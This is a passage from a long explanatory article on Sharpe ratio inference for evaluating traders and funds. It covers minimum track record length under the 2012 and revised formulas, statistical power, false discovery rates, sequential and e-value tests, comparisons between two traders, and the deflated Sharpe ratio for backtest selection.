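| Mortgage arbitrage | 1.72 | 0.999 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Relative value | 1.63 | 0.977 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Distressed securities | 1.43 | 0.990 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Equity market neutral | 1.43 | 0.997 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Market defensive | 1.34 | 0.997 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Macro | 1.32 | 0.997 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Event driven | 1.21 | 0.970 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
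| Systematic diversified | 1.09 | 0.978 | 2.3 | 7.4 |

The shape of the returns strongly affects how long a record must be. Macro funds, which bet on interest rates, currencies and other broad economic movements, had a much lower ratio than funds holding asset-backed bonds, yet both needed between 1.6 and 1.7 years to beat zero. The bond funds' returns had a far larger standard error, 0.153 a month against 0.087, which offset their higher ratio. A multi-strategy index with a ratio of 1.25 missed the 0.5 benchmark with a PSR of 0.943, while systematic diversified funds passed with a lower ratio of 1.09.

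At the other end of the list, funds that specialize in betting against stocks had a ratio of 0.15 and would have needed a 122-year record to show that it was above zero. Technology funds would have needed 50 years. An index of quantitative directional funds would have needed 77,399 years to show that its ratio was above the benchmark of 0.5, because its measured ratio was 0.506 and the gap in the denominator was therefore almost zero. A figure that large means only that the record cannot separate the ratio from the benchmark, and a slightly different ratio would change it by thousands of years.

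López de Prado concluded from the table that only a few styles had done better than luck would explain. That fits a benchmark of 0.5, but most people would take luck to mean a benchmark of zero, which almost all the indexes beat.

Portfolio Optimizer reran the analysis with data for all but three of the indexes and confirmed the nine. A tenth index, in pounds sterling, also passed, but its ratio was 0.327 a month instead of the original 0.181, and Portfolio Optimizer suspected that the two data series differed. The rerun used a risk-free rate of zero. Since its other figures were close to the originals, the slides probably didn't subtract interest either. Bills paid roughly 0.2% a month on average over those years, a large amount for funds with low volatility. One portfolio of hedge fund indexes in the slides averaged 0.60% a month with a standard deviation of 0.73%, a monthly ratio of 0.82.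 Subtracting the interest would cut the ratio to about 0.55.

The nine successes also include styles that hold rarely traded assets, such as distressed debt and mortgage securities. The 2012 formula does not adjust for smoothed prices, so the minimum track record lengths it gives for these styles are probably too short.

That portfolio with a ratio of 0.82 was one of two that López de Prado built from the indexes, and the comparison explains the "efficient frontier" in the 2012 paper's title. He chose its weights to give the highest possible Sharpe ratio, and it had half its money in asset-backed bonds. He chose the weights of the other to give the highest PSR, which produced a lower ratio of 0.71 but spread the money over five styles and left almost no skewness. By the 2012 formula, the portfolio with the lower ratio needed 0.72 years to beat zero and the one with the higher ratio needed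 1.16. López de Prado thought investors should prefer the lower but more certain ratio. (He picked both sets of weights using the same returns on which he then measured the portfolios, so both ratios flatter them.)

### The revised formula

*How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, revisits both the PSR and MinTRL. Its first version dates from September 2025, according to CXO Advisory's summary for investors, *Sharpe Ratio Enhancements* (2025). The journal version appeared in April 2026 as *Sharpe Ratio Inference*. The paper introduces a new standard error for serially correlated returns. It also evaluates the standard error at the benchmark ratio instead of the measured one, and this second change has a larger effect on many records.

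jsharpe (2026), a software package for Sharpe ratio tests, implements this version. Its function for the minimum length calculates V from the benchmark, and the 1 at the front is gone:

MinTRL = V* × (z ÷ (SR − SR*))²

V* = a − b × skewness × SR* + c × (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR*²

The factors a, b and c are the ones given earlier for serial correlation, and all equal 1 when successive returns are uncorrelated. skills.sh reproduces this equation from the March 2026 version of the paper.

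The change follows from the definition of the p-value, which assumes that the null hypothesis is true. The standard error should therefore describe how much measured ratios vary among traders whose true ratio equals the benchmark. For the two-year fund, the 2012 formula used a standard error of 0.34, which is appropriate if the fund's true monthly ratio is 0.458. Under the null hypothesis, the true ratio is zero, and the large-sample standard error is 1/√24, or about 0.20.

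A Wald test uses the error at the measured ratio, and a score test uses the error at the benchmark. If the null hypothesis is true, the measured ratio approaches the benchmark as the record grows, so the two errors converge and the tests agree. They disagree in short records, where a trader can pass only with a measured ratio far above the benchmark. The error at the measured ratio is still the natural choice for a confidence interval, which describes the uncertainty around that ratio without reference to a benchmark.

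When the benchmark is zero, every term in V* that contains SR* vanishes, including those for skewness and kurtosis, which leaves only the serial correlation factor a. The fund then needs (1.645 ÷ 0.456)², or 13.0 months, where 0.456 is its Sharpe ratio recomputed from the rounded average and standard deviation. If neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.2, a is 1.5 and the requirement rises to 19.5 months. Either way, the fund that failed at two years now passes. The page for the *jsharpe* package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, uses the fund as its example and gives a PSR of 0.987, compared with 0.913 under the 2012 formula. With the 0.2 correlation, the PSR is 0.966.

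Against a benchmark above zero, the shape of the returns matters again, though less than before. The fund's requirements in months at 95% confidence are:

| Benchmark | 2012 formula | Revised, no serial correlation | Revised, correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 13 | 19.5 |
| 0.1 a month (0.35 a year) | 56 | 27 | 39 |

The general table changes in the same way. For monthly returns with a skewness of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78, the time needed to show that a measured ratio of 2 exceeds 1 falls from 4.99 years to about 3.5. For daily normal returns, the time barely changes because V was already close to 1, so the rule of 2.7 years divided by the squared gap still holds.

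The revision also reverses the comparison between the two hedge fund portfolios. In a test against zero without serial correlation, the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio now needs four months of data, and the one with the highest PSR under the old formula needs five and a half. Because skewness and kurtosis no longer count, the portfolio with the higher measured ratio always needs the shorter record. An investor may still prefer the smoother portfolio to avoid large losses or to get a narrower confidence interval, but no longer to get a faster test against zero.

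Choosing the benchmark takes more care under the new formula, because it now determines how much the shape of the returns matters. An investor who picked the trader as the best of many would need a higher benchmark, which is the idea behind the deflated Sharpe ratio.

### Testing against zero is a test of the average

A simpler argument gives the same result as the revised formula. Volatility is positive for any trader who takes risk, so the Sharpe ratio is zero exactly when the average excess return is zero. An ordinary t-test of the average excess return therefore also tests whether the true Sharpe ratio is zero. Uncertainty about volatility matters for estimating the size of the ratio, but not for deciding whether it is above zero.

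With a benchmark of zero and no serial correlation, the revised PSR is the t-test with a normal cutoff, so the two are practically the same. López de Prado and colleagues report simulations in which their framework was more reliable than classical t-statistics. Any improvement has to come from accounting for serial correlation, using benchmarks above zero or correcting for testing many strategies.

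The gap between the 2012 formula and a test of the average depends on how often the trader records returns. With a yearly ratio of 2, normal returns and a two-sided 95% cutoff of 1.96, the test of the average requires (1.96 ÷ 2)², or 0.96 years. If the returns are yearly, V is 1 + 2²/2, or 3, so uncertainty about volatility appears to triple the requirement. The 2012 formula then gives 1 + 3 × 0.96, or 3.9 years.

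Few traders report only once a year. With more frequent returns, the same formula, ratio and cutoff give very different answers:

| Returns recorded | 2012 formula | Test of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 3.9 years | 0.96 years |
| Monthly | 1.2 years | 0.96 years |
| Daily | 0.97 years | 0.96 years |

For a trader with daily returns, the fourfold difference shrinks to a few days, so estimating volatility costs very little when returns are normal and frequent. (With yearly returns, 0.96 years could not be enough in any case, because a single return has no standard deviation and so gives no measured Sharpe ratio at all.)

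The gap is much wider for the two-year fund. Its returns are monthly, but the 2012 formula requires a record more than two and a half times as long as the test of the average does. Nearly all of that difference comes from skewness and kurtosis.

When the benchmark is above zero, whether a trader's ratio exceeds it depends on volatility as well as the average return. A trader who averages 6% a year has a ratio of 0.6 at a volatility of 10% and 0.4 at a volatility of 15%, so the same average can fall above or below a benchmark of 0.5. Testing for alpha, however, is again a test of an average, because the analyst has already subtracted the return from market exposure. An investor who wants to know whether a trader adds anything to an index fund can therefore often use a t-test on alpha.

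### Short records with negative skewness

Whether 24 months are ample or much too few for the two-year fund depends on the formula. The revised formula follows the logic of a hypothesis test more closely, but it treats the t-statistic of an unskilled trader as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation for this kind of record. The approximation becomes accurate as the record grows, whatever the shape of the returns, but this can take many years when skewness is strong.

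Even with normal returns, 13 months is slightly too short, because the analyst has estimated the volatility from the same few months. The exact t-test accounts for this by using higher cutoffs in small samples, and under it the fund would need 15 months.

Negative skewness is a more serious problem, because a lucky run with few large losses both raises the average return and lowers the volatility. Such records occur more often than the normal distribution implies, so too many unskilled traders pass.

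An invented trader makes it possible to calculate how many. Take the earlier trader who gains 1% in nine months out of ten and loses 4% in the tenth, and subtract half a percentage point from every month. The new trader gains 0.5% in nine months out of ten and loses 4.5% in the tenth. The average is zero, so the trader has no skill, and the skewness of −2.7 is close to the fund's. If losses come at random, the binomial distribution gives the exact chance of passing a test that should let through 5% (a record without any loss counts as a pass, since its measured volatility is zero):

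| Length of record | Revised test against zero | 2012 test against zero |
|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| 2 years | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 3 years | 11.3% | 2.3% |
| 5 years | 13.7% | 0.2% |
| 10 years | 7.8% | 3.8% |

The percentages change unevenly because the number of losing months must be a whole number. After 13 months, an unskilled trader has a one in four chance of having had no losses, and such a record passes both tests. At two years, the tests still agree, because only a record with no losses can pass either of them. From three years on, their results differ. With one loss in 36 months, the trader has a measured ratio of 0.44 a month and passes the revised test easily. The same record has a measured skewness of −5.7 and a kurtosis of 34, which raise V in the 2012 formula to about 5, so the trader fails the test based on that formula.

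Neither formula achieves its stated 95% confidence. With three to five years of returns, the revised test passes two to three times as many unskilled traders as it should, and it is still too lenient at ten years. The 2012 test becomes far too strict at five years, when it would also fail many skilled traders. It is stricter because it uses a standard error that is not the one implied by the null hypothesis, but for these returns that mistake partly offsets the inaccuracy of the normal approximation.

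A direct correction for skewness gives a middle answer for the fund. To a second approximation, the p-value of a one-sided t-test rises by

−skewness × (2t² + 1) × φ(t) ÷ (6√n)

where t is the t-statistic and φ is the height of the normal curve at t. The fund's t-statistic is 2.23, and the correction adds about 3 percentage points. Its p-value becomes roughly 4%, compared with 1.3% under the revised formula and 8.7% under the 2012 one. (All three assume no serial correlation.) The fund would then pass narrowly at two years, though with 24 returns and such strong skewness even this figure is rough.

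Investors should therefore not treat 13 months as enough for a fund like this one, even though the revised formula states the test better. Three years, close to the 2012 answer, is a more cautious requirement. The two-year fund's record at least includes a large loss, while a similar fund that has been lucky so far will have a measured skewness near zero and therefore a shorter minimum length.

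## Missed skill, false positives and comparing two traders

MinTRL is calculated from a Sharpe ratio that the trader has already earned. An investor planning to try out a trader has to set the length of the trial before any returns exist, and also needs to know how likely a trader with real skill is to pass. Statisticians call this probability the power of the test. López de Prado and colleagues list neglecting power as one of five recurring errors.

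### How long a skilled trader needs

After Y years, a trader with a true yearly ratio of SR will show a measured ratio that varies around SR with a standard error of about 1/√Y. To pass the 95% test against zero, the measured ratio must exceed 1.645/√Y. The chance of that is

power = Φ(SR × √Y − 1.645)

If the true ratio equals the measured one, MinTRL is the length at which SR × √Y equals 1.645. The expression in brackets is then zero, and Φ(0) is 50%, so a trader with a true ratio of 1 has an even chance of passing the test after 2.7 years.

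Researchers often aim for 80% power. A standard normal variable falls below 0.842 with 80% probability, so the expression in brackets must reach 0.842:

years needed = ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ SR)² ≈ 6.2 ÷ SR²

| True yearly ratio | Years for 50% power | Years for 80% power | Years for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 24.7 | 34.3 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

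A trading record must be 2.3 times as long to give an 80% chance of detecting skill as to give a 50% chance. For a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 0.40, the stock market's long-run ratio, an 80% chance requires a record of 39 years.

Published estimates of the necessary length often implicitly assume 50% power. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, calculates that a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years to reach a t-statistic of 2. This is the expected t-statistic after eleven years, so the strategy has only an even chance of passing a cutoff of 2. It would need 22 years for 80% power.

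Gencay also tested a simple trend-following rule on 39 exchange-traded funds. It gained 55% over nine years with a ratio of 0.49, which gives a t-statistic of about 1.5, too low to pass the test. But if 0.49 was also the true ratio, the rule had only a 43% chance of passing. Gencay rightly treats such a failure as a lack of evidence, not as evidence that the rule doesn't work.

Serial correlation, negative skew and fat tails usually lower the power further. For a fund with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 a month (1.73 a year) and a 24-month record, the test has 78% power if returns are independent and normal. With the skewness, kurtosis and serial correlation of the two-year hedge fund discussed earlier, the power is 59%, according to the worked example that skills.sh reproduces from López de Prado and colleagues' paper. Most of the loss comes from the correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring months,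 which on its own would lower the power to 63%.

When power is low, the skilled traders who pass have usually also been lucky. After one year, a trader with a true ratio of 1 needs a measured ratio of at least 1.645 to pass and has a 26% chance of getting it. Those who pass have an average measured ratio of 2.25, so an investor who hires them should expect their ratio to fall by more than half, even though their skill hasn't changed. After 6.2 years, the average among those who pass is only 1.14. O'Connor adds that an analyst whose test keeps rejecting good candidates will try others, and each new candidate brings another chance of a false positive.

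### How many of those who pass have no skill

The false discovery rate is the share of traders who pass the test without having any skill. It depends on the cutoff, the power and the prior, which is the share of candidates who were skilled to begin with:

false discovery rate = cutoff × (1 − prior) ÷ (cutoff × (1 − prior) + power × prior)

Suppose 1,000 funds have two-year records like the hedge fund's, and 100 of them have a true ratio of 0.5 a month while the other 900 have a true ratio of zero. With a 5% cutoff and a power of 0.589, 59 of the skilled funds and 45 of the unskilled ones pass. So 43% of the 104 funds that pass have no skill, even though all 104 have a PSR of at least 95%.

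The actual false discovery rate for such funds is probably higher, because the invented trader with a skewness of −2.7 had an 8% chance of passing at two years. If each unskilled fund had that chance, 72 would pass and the false discovery rate would be 55%.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. For the same fund, with the power recalculated for a 1% cutoff:

| Share of candidates with skill | No skill among those who pass, 5% cutoff | No skill among those who pass, 1% cutoff |
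|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 70% |
| 5% | 62% | 31% |
| 10% | 43% | 18% |
| 25% | 20% | 7% |
| 50% | 8% | 2% |

A stricter cutoff removes many false discoveries but also rejects more skilled traders. If 10% of funds are skilled, lowering the cutoff from 5% to 1% reduces the number of unskilled funds hired from 45 to 9 but raises the number of skilled funds missed from 41 to 58. In an abstract that appears in Quantpedia's *Are Currently Used Significance Levels for Investment Strategies Too Strict?*, López de Prado and Lewis warn that a very low false alarm rate can mean missing a large share of good investments. Harvey and Liu (2020) propose choosing the cutoff by how many misses an investor would accept to avoid one false discovery. An investor who can easily withdraw from a bad fund might accept few misses.

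Waiting longer has a limited benefit if the cutoff stays at 5%. Even if the record were long enough for all 100 skilled funds to pass, 45 unskilled funds would also pass, so 31% of those passing would have no skill. A longer record is more useful if the investor also requires a higher t-statistic, which skilled traders can reach with the extra data.

The 43% is an average over all funds that pass, including some that pass by a wide margin. The actual fund in the worked example had a p-value of 3.4%, and 36% of funds that do at least as well have no skill. But that group also includes funds that did much better. By the same normal approximation, a skilled fund is only about 3.3 times as likely as an unskilled one to have this fund's exact ratio of 0.456 a month. Prior odds of skill of 1 to 9 then become 3.3 to 9, which leaves a 73% chance that this particular fund has no skill.

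That calculation requires an assumption about how good skilled funds are. In *The scientific outlook*, Campbell Harvey recommends the minimum Bayes factor, which avoids this assumption by making the case for luck as weak as the data allow. For a normal test statistic it equals exp(−t²/2), and the investor multiplies it by the prior odds against skill. The fund's t-statistic, adjusted for serial correlation, is 1.82, so the factor is 0.19 and odds of 9 to 1 against skill fall to 1.7 to 1. The chance of no skill is therefore at least 63%. With the same prior, a trader with a measured ratio of 1 needs a record of at least ten years before that lower limit falls to 5%, compared with a MinTRL of 2.7 years.

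### Where the prior comes from

One objection to the false discovery rate is that calculating it requires the share of traders who have skill, which nobody knows, so the result is also a guess. Researchers disagree sharply about estimating such a share from data. Chen (2022), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, studied published rules for predicting stock returns and concluded that at least 75% of them are real, with the tightest estimate at 91%. López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026), in *The False Discovery Rate in Finance*, reject this kind of inference. They prove that the false discovery rate can't be determined from the original data's test statistics when researchers searched through many results and reported a selection. Evidence about the share would then have to come from elsewhere, such as a log of everything the researchers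 tried.

The instructions on skills.sh take that approach. They tell an AI coding agent to search the project's history, count how many ideas someone tried and how many worked, and use 5% if it can't count them. The agent must also list its assumptions so the user can change them. O'Connor suggests reasoning from costs. A fund with no sales charge that holds much the same shares as its benchmark may have about even odds of beating it. The odds may be far lower for an adviser who charges 0.5% to 1% a year, because the adviser has to earn back the fee first.

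Leaving out the prior doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone who misreads a p-value is using a prior without realizing it. López de Prado and colleagues offer Bayesian false discovery rates as a remedy for this misreading. For the two-year fund, a 5% cutoff gives a 5% false discovery rate only if 62% of candidates are skilled. An investor who finds that implausible can't consistently read a 95% PSR as a 95% chance of skill. It seems best to calculate the result for several priors and see whether the decision changes.

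### Checking the record every day

These error rates assume that the investor tests the record once, on a date chosen in advance. Many investors instead check a trader's results every day and act when they seem good enough. An unskilled trader's t-statistic drifts up and down, and with daily checks the trader passes the test if it exceeds 1.645 on any one day.

Testing a trader after one year and again after two raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 8%. If the investor tests daily from the end of year one, about 17% of unskilled traders will have passed by the end of year three and about 26% by the end of year ten, assuming independent normal returns. With no limit on the length of the record, the rate eventually reaches 100%, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains.

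Recalculating MinTRL each day and investing as soon as the record is long enough is the same mistake, because the record reaches its MinTRL at the moment it passes the test. A power calculation doesn't fix this. *Always Valid Inference* simulates users who stop only when the result is significant and they have enough data according to a sample size calculator that uses the effect measured so far. With 10,000 observations, their false alarm rate was still more than twice the intended rate.

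Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test for people who want to check results continuously. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) describes its statistic as a running sum of log-likelihood ratios. For each new return, the evaluator calculates how many times more likely that return would be from a skilled trader than from an unskilled one, takes the logarithm and adds it to the total.

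Suppose the choice is between a true yearly ratio of 1 and a true ratio of zero, and the trader's volatility is 10% a year. With normal returns, the logarithm for one month simplifies to

score = 0.1 × excess return in percentage points − 0.042

The 0.042 is half the square of the skilled trader's monthly ratio. Four months might look like this:

| Month | Excess return | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
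| 1 | +3% | +0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | −1% | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| 3 | +2% | +0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | +4% | +0.36 | 0.63 |

The evaluator sets two limits beforehand. For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, they are ln(0.80 ÷ 0.05) = 2.77 and ln(0.20 ÷ 0.95) = −1.56. The trader passes when the total reaches 2.77 and fails when it drops to −1.56. After four months the total is between the limits, so the trial continues. Equivalently, the trader passes when the monthly excess returns add up to 27.7 percentage points plus 5 for each year of the trial. After three years, the trader needs 42.7 points to pass and fails below −0.6.

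The sequential test takes 3.8 years on average to reach a decision on a trader with a true ratio of 1, and 2.7 years on a trader with no skill. A single test with the same error rates takes 6.2 years for both. Wald and Wolfowitz proved the sequential test optimal for independent observations. *Universal tradeoff relation between speed, uncertainty, and dissipation in nonequilibrium stationary states* (2021), a physics paper, briefly reviews this history.

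These are averages, and some trials run much longer than 6.2 years. The evaluator must also know the volatility and choose the skilled trader's ratio in advance. A trader with a true ratio of 0.5, halfway between the two hypotheses, passes about 36% of the time. Mixture versions of the test average over many possible ratios so the evaluator doesn't have to pick one.

Another sequential method uses e-values and makes almost no assumptions about the shape of the returns. An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) shows that rejecting the null hypothesis when the e-value reaches 20 gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%. In *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), Ramdas and Wang point out that a trader's compounded return, measured relative to the risk-free rate,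 is an e-value. On this measure, a trader without skill can expect to end each month with no more than at the start, so $100 should on average stay at $100 or less. Ville's inequality extends the 5% limit to continuous checking, so such a trader has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $100 into $2,000.

For a trader who beats bills by 10% a year at a volatility of 10%, a twentyfold gain takes about 32 years. The evaluator can shorten this by calculating what a hypothetical account would have earned with larger positions. At five times the trader's returns, the account takes about eight years on average to grow twentyfold. At ten times, the best multiple for this trader, it takes about six. The four months above, at five times the trader's returns, give an e-value of 1.15 × 0.95 × 1.10 × 1.20, or 1.44. Dividing 1 by an e-value gives a valid p-value, according to *False discovery rate control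 with e-values* (2020). The p-value here is 69%.

The evaluator must choose the multiple before each month's return arrives and keep it low enough that no possible loss takes the account below zero. If both conditions are met, the guarantee holds even for traders with rare large losses or changing volatility, for whom the PSR can be badly wrong. The guarantee can still fail when prices are smoothed, because an unskilled fund's next reported return is likely to be good after a good month.

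This protection requires a longer record. With the best multiple, 80% of traders with a true ratio of 1 pass within 8.6 years, compared with 6.2 years for a single test on a fixed date. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) likewise notes that e-value methods often lose substantial power when the sample size is capped. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) looks for less demanding thresholds that keep the guarantee. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) uses the same approach to check forecasts of financial risk, where supervisors may want to step in as soon as a model starts to fail.

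An investor who combines a prior with a likelihood ratio doesn't need to correct for repeated checks. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) explains that stopping at a favourable moment makes the data more likely under both skill and luck by the same factor, so the likelihood ratio doesn't change. The investor's conclusion is still only as reliable as the prior and the return-to-risk ratio assumed for a skilled trader.

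### Comparing two traders

Choosing between two traders is harder than testing one against zero, because both measured ratios contain errors. Each has a variance of about 1/Y. If the traders' returns have a correlation of ρ, so do the errors, approximately, and the variance of the difference is

1/Y + 1/Y − 2ρ/Y = 2(1 − ρ)/Y

Setting the difference equal to 1.645 standard errors gives the length for 50% power, and 2.487 standard errors gives the length for 80%. To tell a true ratio of 1.0 from one of 0.5 takes:

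| Correlation between the traders | Years for 50% power | Years for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6 | 49.5 |
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| 0.8 | 4.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.95 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

If the two traders' returns are uncorrelated, comparing them takes twice as long as testing the better trader against a fixed benchmark of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, the two tests take equally long, and at higher correlations the comparison is faster.

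Two traders are easier to compare when their returns are correlated, because shared luck cancels out. If both hold American stocks, a market rally lifts both records and is little evidence of which trader chooses better. Suppose each has a volatility of 10%. The yearly difference between their returns has a volatility of 14% if they are uncorrelated but only 6% at a correlation of 0.8, so the same advantage is much easier to see. For this to work, they must trade in the same markets on the same days. Comparing one trader's ten-year record with another's three-year record from a different period leaves a standard error of 0.66 on the difference between their annual Sharpe ratios, and market conditions may have changed in between.

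In realistic cases, even decades of returns are often too few to show that one portfolio has a higher ratio than another. O'Connor considers a portfolio with a true ratio of 0.15 a month, or 0.52 a year, and a benchmark with 0.10 a month, or 0.35 a year. If the two have a correlation of 0.8, a two-sided 5% test detects the difference only 32% of the time after thirty years and 78% after a century. By contrast, thirty years give an 81% chance of showing that the portfolio's ratio is above zero.

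O'Connor also criticises a 2008 paper by Ledoit and Wolf for not discussing the power of the test it introduced, which is widely used to compare two Sharpe ratios. The paper's example compared two hedge funds over ten years. O'Connor calculated the correlation between the funds' returns as 0.00, which leaves the test with so little power that failing to find a difference is only weak evidence that the Sharpe ratios are similar.

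Comparing two traders can take a long time even when their returns are highly correlated, because traders with similar returns often have similar skill. If their true Sharpe ratios differ by only 0.1, reaching 80% power takes 62 years even at a correlation of 0.95. Pav's simulations with several assets in *A post hoc test on the Sharpe ratio* (2019) also showed that power rises with correlation but often stays low.

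Testing each trader separately against zero can mislead when the aim is to choose between them. In a Portfolio Optimizer example with 52 weeks of simulated returns from two strategies, strategy 2 passes at 95% and strategy 1 doesn't. But the PSR for the difference between them, which replaces the fixed benchmark with the other strategy's measured Sharpe ratio, gives strategy 2 a score of only 48%, no better than a coin flip. Strategy 2 did have the higher true ratio, although its measured ratio was lower. Portfolio Optimizer suggests dividing the money between the two according to this score and updating the split every week.

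When returns are serially correlated or far from normal, analysts can estimate the error by resampling the records. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026), which compares portfolios built with help from language models, draws random blocks of consecutive dates, which preserves much of the correlation over time. It uses the same dates for every strategy to preserve the correlation between them. Resampling cannot add information to a short record, and the paper treats its p-values only as a sign of which strategy may be better.

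The length of record needed to test a forecaster also depends on what the forecaster is compared with. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, simulated 50 rounds of predictions, which were more than enough to distinguish the agents from random guessing (the t-statistic was about 7 in absolute value). Distinguishing them from the market's consensus forecast with 80% power would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions, roughly four to forty times as many as the simulation contained.

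## Picking the best of many strategies

So far, the investor has chosen a trader before looking at the returns, but often the returns determine the choice. A researcher runs hundreds of backtests and keeps the best one, or an investor sorts funds by Sharpe ratio and considers the top ones first. The top strategy or fund may reflect skill, but it has probably benefited from luck too, and an ordinary p-value doesn't account for the candidates it beat.

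### How good the best of many looks

After one year, a strategy with no skill has a 2.3% chance of showing a Sharpe ratio of 2 or more. If a researcher tries 100 independent strategies, all without skill, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them reaches 2. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for the average height of the best measured ratio, known as the expected maximum:

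expected maximum = s × [(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here N is the number of independent trials and s is the standard deviation of their measured ratios. Z is the inverse of the normal distribution, which turns 0.95 into 1.645. The constants e and γ are about 2.718 and 0.577.

On average, one of the N trials exceeds the level Z(1 − 1/N), and the best trial is usually a little above that level. For large N, the maximum of N normal variables approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose standard form has an average of γ. The gap between the two Z values sets the scale of the maximum's distribution, so the formula adds γ times that gap to the first Z value.

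With 45 trials, the two Z values are 2.01 and 2.40, so the expression in square brackets is 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40 = 2.24. Without skill, the yearly ratio has a standard deviation of about 1/√Y after Y years. The best of 45 useless strategies will therefore have, on average, a yearly ratio of 2.24 after one year and 1.00 after five. The approximation is slightly high when N is small. For 100 trials and one year it gives 2.53, and a simulation in the blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) gave 2.50.

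Bailey and colleagues also ran such a search on about four years of randomly generated prices. Their trading rule entered the market on a fixed day of each month, and they varied the day, the holding period, the loss at which to exit and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and by the PSR, the chance of such a result without skill was below 1%. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar search that found a rule with a ratio of 1.59. On fresh random prices, the same rule had a ratio of −0.18.

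### The minimum backtest length

Setting the expected maximum equal to a given ratio and solving for the number of years gives the minimum backtest length (MinBTL):

MinBTL = (factor ÷ ratio)²

The factor is the expression in square brackets. A simpler upper limit is 2 ln(N) ÷ ratio², which gives 7.6 years for 45 trials and a ratio of 1, compared with 5.0 from the full formula. For a measured ratio of 1:

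| Independent trials | Factor | MinBTL | Years until only 5% of searches reach 1 by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.39 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 | 15.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 14.9 | 19.5 |

When a researcher tries 45 useless strategies on five years of data, the best one has a ratio of 1 on average and reaches at least 1 about 44% of the time. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they write that a researcher who tries more than 45 configurations on that much data is "almost guaranteed" to find a ratio of 1. The last column shows how much longer the backtest must be to bring the chance of reaching 1 down to 5%.

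MinTRL and MinBTL are easy to confuse. MinTRL applies to a single record at a chosen confidence level and doesn't account for how many other strategies anyone tried. MinBTL depends on the number of strategies tried but has no confidence level. At a Sharpe ratio of 1, MinBTL for ten strategies is 2.5 years, less than the 2.7 years MinTRL requires for one strategy at 95% confidence. Bailey and colleagues therefore call MinBTL a necessary but not sufficient condition.

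Selection alone is less likely to produce a high ratio in a long backtest than in a short one. In the momentum example from *Backtesting and Validation*, the best rule had a ratio of 1.8 over twenty years. The notes count 36 versions of the rule, although the choices they list multiply to 72. With either number of useless rules, the best would average only about 0.5 over the same period. If a researcher actually reported a ratio of 1.8, more likely explanations would be a real effect, missing trading costs, an error in the data or far more trials than the researcher admitted.

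### The deflated Sharpe ratio

MinBTL shows whether a ratio is higher than the average result of a lucky search, but not how convincingly. To measure this, *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) uses the expected maximum as the PSR's benchmark. The result is the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR), which is a probability despite its name.

The blog post works through a strategy with a yearly ratio of 2.5, the best of 100 trials. The backtest covers 1,250 days, and the returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The yearly ratios of the 100 trials have a variance of 0.5. The calculation takes five steps:

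1. The standard deviation across the trials is √0.5, or 0.71.
2. The factor for 100 trials is 2.53, so the benchmark is 0.71 × 2.53, or 1.79 a year.
3. Dividing by √252 turns the measured ratio into 0.1575 a day and the benchmark into 0.1127. The gap is 0.0448.
4. The variance term from the PSR is V = 1 + 3 × 0.1575 + (9 ÷ 4) × 0.1575², or 1.53.
5. The DSR is Φ(0.0448 × √1249 ÷ √1.53) = Φ(1.28), or 0.90.

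The strategy fails at 95% confidence. If it had been the only trial, its PSR against zero would have been above 0.9999. It would have passed if it had been the best of 45 or fewer trials. To pass with every other figure unchanged, the backtest would have to cover 8.2 years instead of five. Evaluating the standard error at the benchmark, as the revised PSR does, raises the DSR only to 0.91.

The blog post describes the result as a 90% chance that the strategy's true ratio is positive, which is the usual misreading of a p-value.

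A DSR of 0.5 means that the winner did as well as the best of N useless strategies would on average. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested 901 versions of a rule that trades PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a DSR of 0.423.

The spread of results across the trials deserves as much attention as the number of trials. Over 1,250 days, luck alone would give the yearly Sharpe ratios a variance of about 0.2, but in the example it is 0.5. At the lower variance, the benchmark would have been 1.14 and the strategy would have passed with a DSR of 0.993. The extra variance may arise because some of the 100 strategies are truly better than others, in which case real differences in skill are what raise the benchmark.

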